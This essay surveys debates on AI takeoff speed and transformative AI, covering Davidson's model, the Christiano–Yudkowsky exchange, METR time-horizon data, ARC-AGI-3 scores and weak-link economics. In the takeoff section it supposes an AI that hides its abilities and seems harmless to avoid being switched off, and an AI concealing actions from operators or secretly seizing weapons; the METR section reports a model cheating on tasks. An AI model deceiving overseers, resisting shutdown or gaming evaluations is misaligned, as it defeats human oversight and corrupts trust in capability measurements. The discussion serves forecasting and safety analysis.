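Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff by what AI can do, not by its effect on the economy. It counts the time from when AI could do 20 per cent of human work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still very steep.

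Davidson's model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms lower the requirement while companies buy more chips. The length of the takeoff depends on how much more computing power AI needs to do all human work than to do a fifth of it, and on how quickly companies close this gap. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute, which counts both added chips and better algorithms, grows 20-fold a year, the takeoff lasts about three years.

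The same takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by another. Suppose AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human work to all of it in three years, and becomes superintelligent a year later. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff. Christiano would call it slow if firms adopt the early systems widely enough to double the economy over four years, and fast if firms hardly use them and the superintelligence then doubles output on its own.

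### Speed, continuity and start date

How fast a takeoff is, how smooth the progress behind it is and when it begins can vary independently. A "slow" takeoff therefore need not be gradual or far off, though people often take the word to mean both. Two hypothetical worlds illustrate this.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company finds a new training method in 2028, and its next model is five years ahead of the trend. Firms need time to adopt the model, so world output grows by 20 per cent a year until 2036 and only then starts doubling annually. In a second scenario, AI improves smoothly but hardly affects world output until 2040, when output begins a tenfold rise that takes one year.

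| World output (2026 = 1) | Jump in 2028, slow takeoff | No jump, fast takeoff in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2032 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2036 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2040 | 73 | 1.5 |
| 2041 | 146 | 15 |

By 2032 the economy has more than doubled in the slow-takeoff world, while people in the fast-takeoff world have noticed nothing unusual. Christiano had this kind of comparison in mind when he argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner.

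Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the point in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky called the argument disingenuous because it assumes a fixed date for superintelligence and covers only what happens before then. He thought people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches the top long afterwards. The table isn't evidence against him, because its early start date is an assumption. If the slow takeoff had begun in 2045, everything in it would have come later than in the fast takeoff.

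### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that the takeoff might never appear in economic output. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no years of 30 or 300 per cent growth beforehand.

He gave two main reasons. One is that regulation and habit keep useful technology out of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time, because trials and approval take up nearly all of it. An AI that seized power wouldn't need anyone's approval. The other reason is that an AI might hide its abilities. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people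 to switch it off once they realise how close it is, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Economic growth during that year would be lower than the AI's abilities allow.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has made a more general version of the objection. He argues that what matters most is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. This could come well before or well after economic growth accelerates, though he thinks it will probably come before. For example, an AI that secretly gained control of a country's weapons would have decided much of the outcome without raising economic output.

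Christiano answers that economic output is a good barometer for AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He argues that an AI able to overpower a government would also be worth an enormous amount to companies, and that a somewhat weaker AI would be worth a lot too. This is plausible if companies are free to use the weaker AI and have time to deploy it, but a very rapid takeoff would leave them little time.

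Christiano's own recent forecasts show how his economic definition of takeoff could miss events he worries about. Alexander reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. World output couldn't double over any four-year period by then, so a takeover on that schedule would either be fast by his definition or, if output never doubled in a year afterwards, count as neither a fast nor a slow takeoff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes warnings about the next few months as outliers, even among people who fear extreme risks from AI.

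Economic output is still useful for estimating how much ordinary people and governments will have noticed before the most powerful systems arrive. But to judge the danger, one has to look at what AI can do and whether its abilities grow steadily or in jumps.

### Does someone build a slightly worse version first?

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions built on one another for decades and nobody could name the moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected AI to leap to superintelligence over a period of between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought that the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced. Christiano later defended the gradual view without that assumption.

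His argument has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version.
2. If many people are trying to build the technology, one of them will build the worse version first.
3. The worse version has almost as much impact.

It follows that AI that transforms the world somewhat will arrive before AI that transforms it completely.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but thinks it is nearly trivial, because one can always find a precursor by looking hard enough. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't slower aeroplanes.

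The second premise depends on how well companies spot good ideas. Yudkowsky thinks institutions miss obvious opportunities all the time. His example was the failure to keep building vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. If companies have overlooked a simple and powerful idea, the one that finds it could leap ahead. Christiano thinks such oversights become rare when the rewards are large, because they attract more people to the work. The huge growth in AI investment since their debate makes his premise more plausible, but money tends to go to methods that already work, and the overlooked idea could lie elsewhere.

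Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Yudkowsky asked which cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin, implying that none did. He also argued that a slightly more capable AI can behave completely differently once it crosses a threshold. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act at once.

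Alexander's main example is human evolution. He says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a cleverer ape, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, a system at the chimpanzee's level will be nearly useless, and the next one might take over the world.

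Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for technological ability, so even easy changes that would have improved their technology weren't selected for. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, and will take each small gain as soon as they find it.

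Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the jump matters less than its having been possible. He argued that evolution changes only a few genes at a time, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to make physics, metallurgy and everything else possible together. Engineers might stumble on a similar change. He admitted that the AI of 2021 had gained a shallower kind of generality by a different route, from huge amounts of data. The example therefore shows that a jump is possible but gives little guidance on how likely one is with current methods. Alexander also thought it deserved little weight.

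Smooth progress in AI's abilities wouldn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because he allows that a curve may look smooth once someone has found the right thing to plot. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Christiano's argument requires both a smooth curve and systems in the middle of it that are useful enough to change the economy.

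### Jumps in earlier technologies

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. For each measure of performance, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new invention had delivered at once. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that clearly caused large jumps.

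Those numbers don't give a base rate, because the team deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this with a separate survey of technologies and estimated a rate of about 24 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent, because people had worked on AI for sixty years and had probably found many of the easy improvements. He also saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky predicts a jump near the human level, which is less likely than a jump at some point in the technology's history.

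The causes of the jumps are more informative than their number. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 40 kilometres high, about six times the previous record for any man-made object, but it did little to help the war effort. Large jumps are much easier to make on one feature that few people have been trying to improve than on overall usefulness, which supports Christiano's view.

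The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic supports Yudkowsky's view that progress can jump. Aircraft had been improving for years, but ships held the record for the fastest crossing because no aircraft had enough range to make it. Once one did, the record jumped, even though aircraft had improved steadily. Automation could jump in the same way if companies can't remove human supervisors until AI is reliable enough to work without them.

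### METR's time-horizon trend

For AI itself, the longest consistent record is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long people take to do a set of tasks, fits a curve to a model's results on the same tasks, and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model's success rate can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

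Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted these results much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. They suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. It also reports that METR again found exponential growth in some abilities in its November 2026 update, which included much longer tasks.

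One reason to doubt that the pace picked up is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that learns to do the shortest of them can soon do most of the others. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

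This might explain a burst of progress in 2024, when the best models were passing through that range, but it can't explain the growth that followed. The horizon rose from about 4 to 50 minutes between early 2024 and early 2025, then to about 12 hours over the next year. It grew 12-fold to 15-fold each year, but the second year's growth came entirely from the harder part of the scale. If Fithian is right, AI's abilities grew more in the second year than in the first.

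The most recent data points are too imprecise to reveal a jump. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the margin of error on the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model could have been anywhere from barely better than the old one to vastly better.

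METR had too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Another problem arose in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

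In November METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AGI isn't a milestone, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. Yudkowsky expects AI eventually to find a core of general intelligence that improves every ability together. Such uneven results suggest that no company has found this core yet, but they can't show whether it exists.

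### A step or a steeper slope?

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

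A single leap and a lasting acceleration can look the same over a short period. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models. If Mythos brought a year's worth of progress at once and the old pace then resumed, Anthropic would stay one year ahead of its earlier trend. If the pace doubled, its lead over that trend would grow by a year every year.

Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone fit a single leap, but that the unreleased models METR included don't. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that there was both a substantial jump with Mythos and faster progress since then, at 1.63 times the earlier rate. All of these lines depend heavily on which models people include, because the graph has so few.

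Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress also looks slower at OpenAI, whose models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of Epoch AI's capability index, while dprkay reads a recent trend of 29 points a year from Anthropic's version. The two versions may not use the same scale, but an industry-wide acceleration should appear in both.

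### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI revenue, rather than benchmarks, to test whether takeoff is slow or fast. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and if it is fast, they should earn less. He didn't know how much less, so he gave equal probability to each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Each step that AI revenue passes without explosive growth rules out some of the fast scenarios.

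| Annual AI revenue reached | Fast scenarios ruled out | Odds of a slow takeoff multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One-third | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | Half | 2 |
| $100 billion | Two-thirds | 3 |
| $1 trillion | Five-sixths | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. This was too cautious, as OpenAI alone reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Someone who had started with even odds and accepted his method would by then have put the chance of a slow takeoff above two-thirds.

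Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the method. He said his view concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so it doesn't predict what today's language models will earn. The translation industry alone takes in about $60 billion a year, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to stall below $1 billion. Language models could become as important as the internet and then level off, and a different kind of AI could still take off suddenly later.

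Christiano accepted that the early steps might be weak evidence for someone like Byrnes, and that the whole test might depend on the step from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. But he insisted that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must expect weaker AI to stop somewhere short of transforming the economy, and should say where. This seems right, because without a stopping point the prediction would be compatible with any amount of revenue until the day of the takeoff.

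The growth *rate* of revenue is evidence against slow takeoff, though. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition only if AI's output roughly triples each year, or grows more slowly, as it catches up with human output. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion at the end of 2023, so it grew slightly more than threefold a year, almost exactly at that threshold. Anthropic's has grown far faster. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, cites the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said that it had grown at an annualised rate of 85-fold over five months, and 17-fold over the last three of them. These are second-hand numbers for one company, and Wiblin noted that Anthropic's revenue would equal world output by early 2028 if the trend continued, so growth has to slow down. But if total AI revenue kept growing even fivefold a year until AI rivalled human workers, Christiano would be wrong that takeoff is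 slow, even though he would be right that weaker AI is useful.

Revenue is also only a rough measure of output. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, and some of what they pay would otherwise have gone to other software.

### ARC-AGI-3: a jump in ability or in the test?

The most striking candidate for a recent jump is in scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. The best score on the standard setup rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserved its reasoning. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, also on an adapted setup, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

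Greg Kamradt, president of the organisation behind the test, called the September result "a meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, disagreed and credited the "harness", the software around the model. ARC Prize's full results show how much the setup matters.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
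|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra nearly solved the test on every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent when it wasn't. The gap between March's result and 99.9 or 100 per cent is therefore partly due to a change in the software. Running the March models with their reasoning preserved would show how much of the gap that change explains.

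The setup can't explain the whole rise, because even Astra's worst score under standard conditions was more than 17 times the best score in March. The rise between March and September was also unusual when measured in odds (the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed), which give a fairer comparison because percentages bunch up near zero and 100. On the standard setup, the odds rose at least 160-fold in those six months. Between September and November they rose 1.4-fold, a pace that would have brought only a 2.3-fold increase in six months.

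ARC Prize's own analysis suggests that the jump in Astra's score came from crossing a threshold. Its staff saw an almost binary pattern, in which a model that had worked out the rules of a game generally played it about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in working out the rules can therefore take a model from near zero to near full marks. As with the first flight across the Atlantic, steady improvement can produce a sudden rise when it crosses the kind of threshold Yudkowsky describes. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games after the test came out, which would have raised its score more than its general ability.

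If Astra's general ability had jumped as much, its results on other measures should have jumped too. OpenAI's results on its capability index and its own research tasks improved quickly during 2026, but by far less than 160-fold. In November, Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models tasks from its own work, and none of them met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The rise on ARC-AGI-3 resembles the Paris Gun more than the atomic bomb. It was probably a real jump in one skill, working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but the test and its adapted setup made it look much larger.

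## Whether society could be transformed before AGI

An AI that excels at one skill and does poorly at others isn't AGI, but it could still change society if the skill is important enough. Karnofsky (2016), who was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy to fund, used the term "transformative AI" partly to include such systems. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he used it to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

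### Defining AI by its effects

This definition leaves out how the AI works and how closely it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and that doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Suppose an AI could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, but could do little else. If it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, it would be transformative without being AGI. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it meant an extremely large change, which may differ from what others mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

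One drawback is that nobody can be sure an AI is transformative until the transition has happened. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- **Research:** it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Work:** it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
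- **AI-based technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The work condition resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so a single system that met it would probably be AGI or close to it. Several narrow systems could also meet it together. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used a definition that allows for this: AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work.

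*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformation into grades according to how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is. Every grade requires "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources. For example, removing electricity now would probably kill a great many people, and no treaty could erase the great powers' knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.

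| Grade | Change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Irreversible change mainly in one field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Broad | Irreversible change in most important parts of life, probably with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radical | The same, but extreme enough to transform measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

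Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the middle grade "transformative AI", but Karnofsky uses the term only for what they call the radical grade. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be "transformative" while one expects a change as large as electricity and the other expects one as large as the Industrial Revolution.

A smaller transformation doesn't always lead to a larger one. Steam power began in a few industries and helped remake the whole economy, while nuclear weapons mostly changed war and diplomacy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also caution that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change without a smaller transformation first as a warning.

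### How little automation might be enough

AI might change the economy before it does most jobs. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth could become explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research. About 8 per cent would be enough to double long-run growth.

The threshold is low because investment in AI can add to the workforce. Today a firm can reinvest its profits in more machines, but the economy as a whole can't buy more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less. If AI can do some of the workers' tasks, the larger workforce produces more, which pays for more AI and more research. Growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to reaching this threshold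 as automating one in the production of final goods.

An AI that did 13 per cent of tasks would be far from AGI. This gives some mathematical support to Christiano's view that weaker AI will partly transform the world before stronger AI transforms it completely. But the figure depends on the assumption that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues think that real economies have bottlenecks, and add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

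### Many services in place of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that society could have the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI is a growing collection of services that each perform a limited task. A translation service, for example, takes in one text and produces another. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it would have no reason to do anything else.

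The collection of services becomes general because one of them develops new services. If a hospital needs software that no one has built, the development service interprets the request, suggests designs, and builds and tests a system. No single product has to be able to do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the model's comprehensiveness takes the place of the generality in AGI.

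Drexler argues that AI research will speed up because advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This would not require any system to rewrite itself. His argument assumes a great deal, since critics of fast progress mostly doubt that AI will be able to take over *every* task. But society could change a lot before AI could do them all, and he expected high-level services to exist before any general agent did.

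Drexler reviewed his services model four years later in an update to *Reframing Superintelligence*. He had expected specialised systems, so the main technical surprise since the original report was that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them even though services reduced the need for them.

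That weakens his prediction about the order of events. If the cheapest way to provide a thousand services is to train one very general model, AGI might arrive before companies have spread the services through the economy. His update also gives a reason to think services will remain important: developers can easily adapt a general model to a particular task. A firm may buy a narrow accounting service without caring what else the underlying model can do.

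Whether a complete set of services would come before AGI also depends partly on how AGI is defined. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole product with all its tools, so a collection that could do any cognitive task might count as AGI by their standard. Drexler's model is a clear case of transformation before AGI only while the collection still has large gaps in what it can do.

### When one ability is enough

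Nuclear weapons changed international politics without being useful for much else. A single AI ability might be as consequential, and the most obvious candidate is research. Karnofsky later called AI that could take over research and development PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". According to AISafety.info's summary, he argues that such AI would be enough for an explosive impact even if it wasn't AGI.

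Some AI abilities might transform society without much technical progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology could permanently change the power of governments over their citizens, and that swarms of armed drones could permanently change war.

Finding flaws in software is another candidate, because most institutions now depend on software. The economist Charles Jones argues that a narrow ability may generally do harm sooner than good, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Breaking one link can ruin the chain, while improving one does little. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker needs only one flaw, whereas raising everyone's income requires progress on nearly everything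 at once.

### The tasks that AI can't do

The main objection to transformation before AGI uses the same reasoning about chains. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, all necessary. If AI does five of them instantly, output doubles. If it does nine, output rises tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about AI research. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so a system with important gaps achieves far less than a complete one.

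Economists call this the weak-links or O-ring theory, after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite precedent, the growth of computing power. A desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

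Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the theory. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of software, which they put at 2 per cent of the American economy, would raise output by about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent figure covers only the industry that publishes software, so it leaves out programmers at banks and car makers. They also calculate that if AI did everything a remote worker can do on a computer, and this work accounted for half of all pay, or a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

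This result is a problem for the idea of transformative AI. An AI that did half of all paid work would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition, and many people would call it AGI. Yet a rise in output of less than a fifth is about a decade of ordinary growth, far less than the Industrial Revolution brought. If Jones and Tonetti are right, transformation will come some time after AGI, when machines can also do most of the work that isn't done at a desk.

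Their calculation is sensitive to the elasticity, however. At 0.75 instead of 0.3, the same automation would multiply output by 3.4. It also leaves out the effect of AI on research, which they add in a second model. There, automation leads to more ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. They simulated two versions of the future:

- **AI continues past patterns:** growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed the same.
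- **The whole economy improves like the computer industry:** growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti don't rule out explosive growth, but they argue that even the extreme version takes decades, because growth can't explode until machines have taken over the last weak links.

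Jones and Tonetti estimate from American history that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, business productivity would have lost 87 per cent of its growth up to 2023, however good the existing machines became. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum figure for the machines' advantage in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The dates in their simulations depend on this measurement, though the general logic of weak links does not.

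### Reorganised work and new products

Jones and Tonetti's one-off calculation holds everything else fixed, so people whose work AI takes over don't move to the remaining tasks, though in practice many would. The table compares their result with a simple extension in which everyone moves and is equally good at the remaining work. Both use an elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of the economy automated | Output if nobody moves | Output if everybody moves |
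|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |

The right-hand column is too optimistic, since a programmer can't become a nurse overnight, but it shows how much depends on workers moving to other jobs. Automating a third of the economy would still fall far short of an industrial revolution. Automating 90 per cent would bring a large gain even if workers didn't move, but it would be transformative only if they did.

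Some of the movement happens inside jobs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a "focus" mechanism, in which workers spend the time freed by automation on their remaining tasks and do them better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend longer on the client's strategy. Clients get a better service for less money, and more of them may come. But Gans also describes a case where clients want no more legal work than before and firms need fewer lawyers.

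Partial automation may achieve even less than the simple arithmetic suggests. According to *Workflows and Automation*, performing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. An engineer who never writes code, for example, may become worse at judging it. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a job adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds much more, because the firm can then hand the whole sequence over to machines. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes the economist Philip Trammell, who expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first.

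This supports the sceptics' view that AI with large gaps won't transform the economy. But it also means that small effects today are poor evidence of small effects later, because the gains should come late and in large steps.

Innovation might also remove the bottleneck. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas firms would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. It also suggests treating AI as a growing supply of digital workers, since slow growth in human labour is what mainly limits growth in their model. A new product can also make a task unnecessary. Email removed the need to deliver many messages by post, without making postal workers any faster.

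How far these replies succeed depends on which tasks remain. Better sensors might ease a shortage of building inspectors. Jones and Tonetti give harder examples, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Parents may not want a cheaper substitute for the teacher, however capable it is.

New products also make economic growth a less reliable sign of transformation. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows by 1 per cent a year. People already have nearly all the food they want, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth drifts down towards 1 per cent, even though everyone has as much food as before and music as well. AI could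 likewise change life enormously by creating new things to buy, while GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

### What changed in 2026

Mathematics has changed more than almost any other field. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Besides proving the Riemann hypothesis, AI disproved two well-known conjectures. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart, according to The Decoder. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

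Even in mathematics, human understanding is a weak link. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Nobody is going to read the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. If understanding is the goal, AI has greatly increased the supply of one input, solutions, but people still have to provide much of the rest.

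The discovery of software vulnerabilities has changed as quickly. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security.

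Fixing the software flaws that AI finds is the bottleneck. VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public list of these flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about one fixed in every 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Attackers have exploited a steady 1.4 per cent or so of recorded flaws. If that share holds and the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited will double too.

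An episode in October showed how much a single flaw can matter. Researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, reported two critical flaws. News of the flaws spread before the fixes were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The episode illustrated Jones's asymmetry, though it did little harm.

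Programming shows the gap between activity and results most clearly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't keep pace either, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Writing code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work and every other step took as long as before. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent until firms also sped up design, review and testing.

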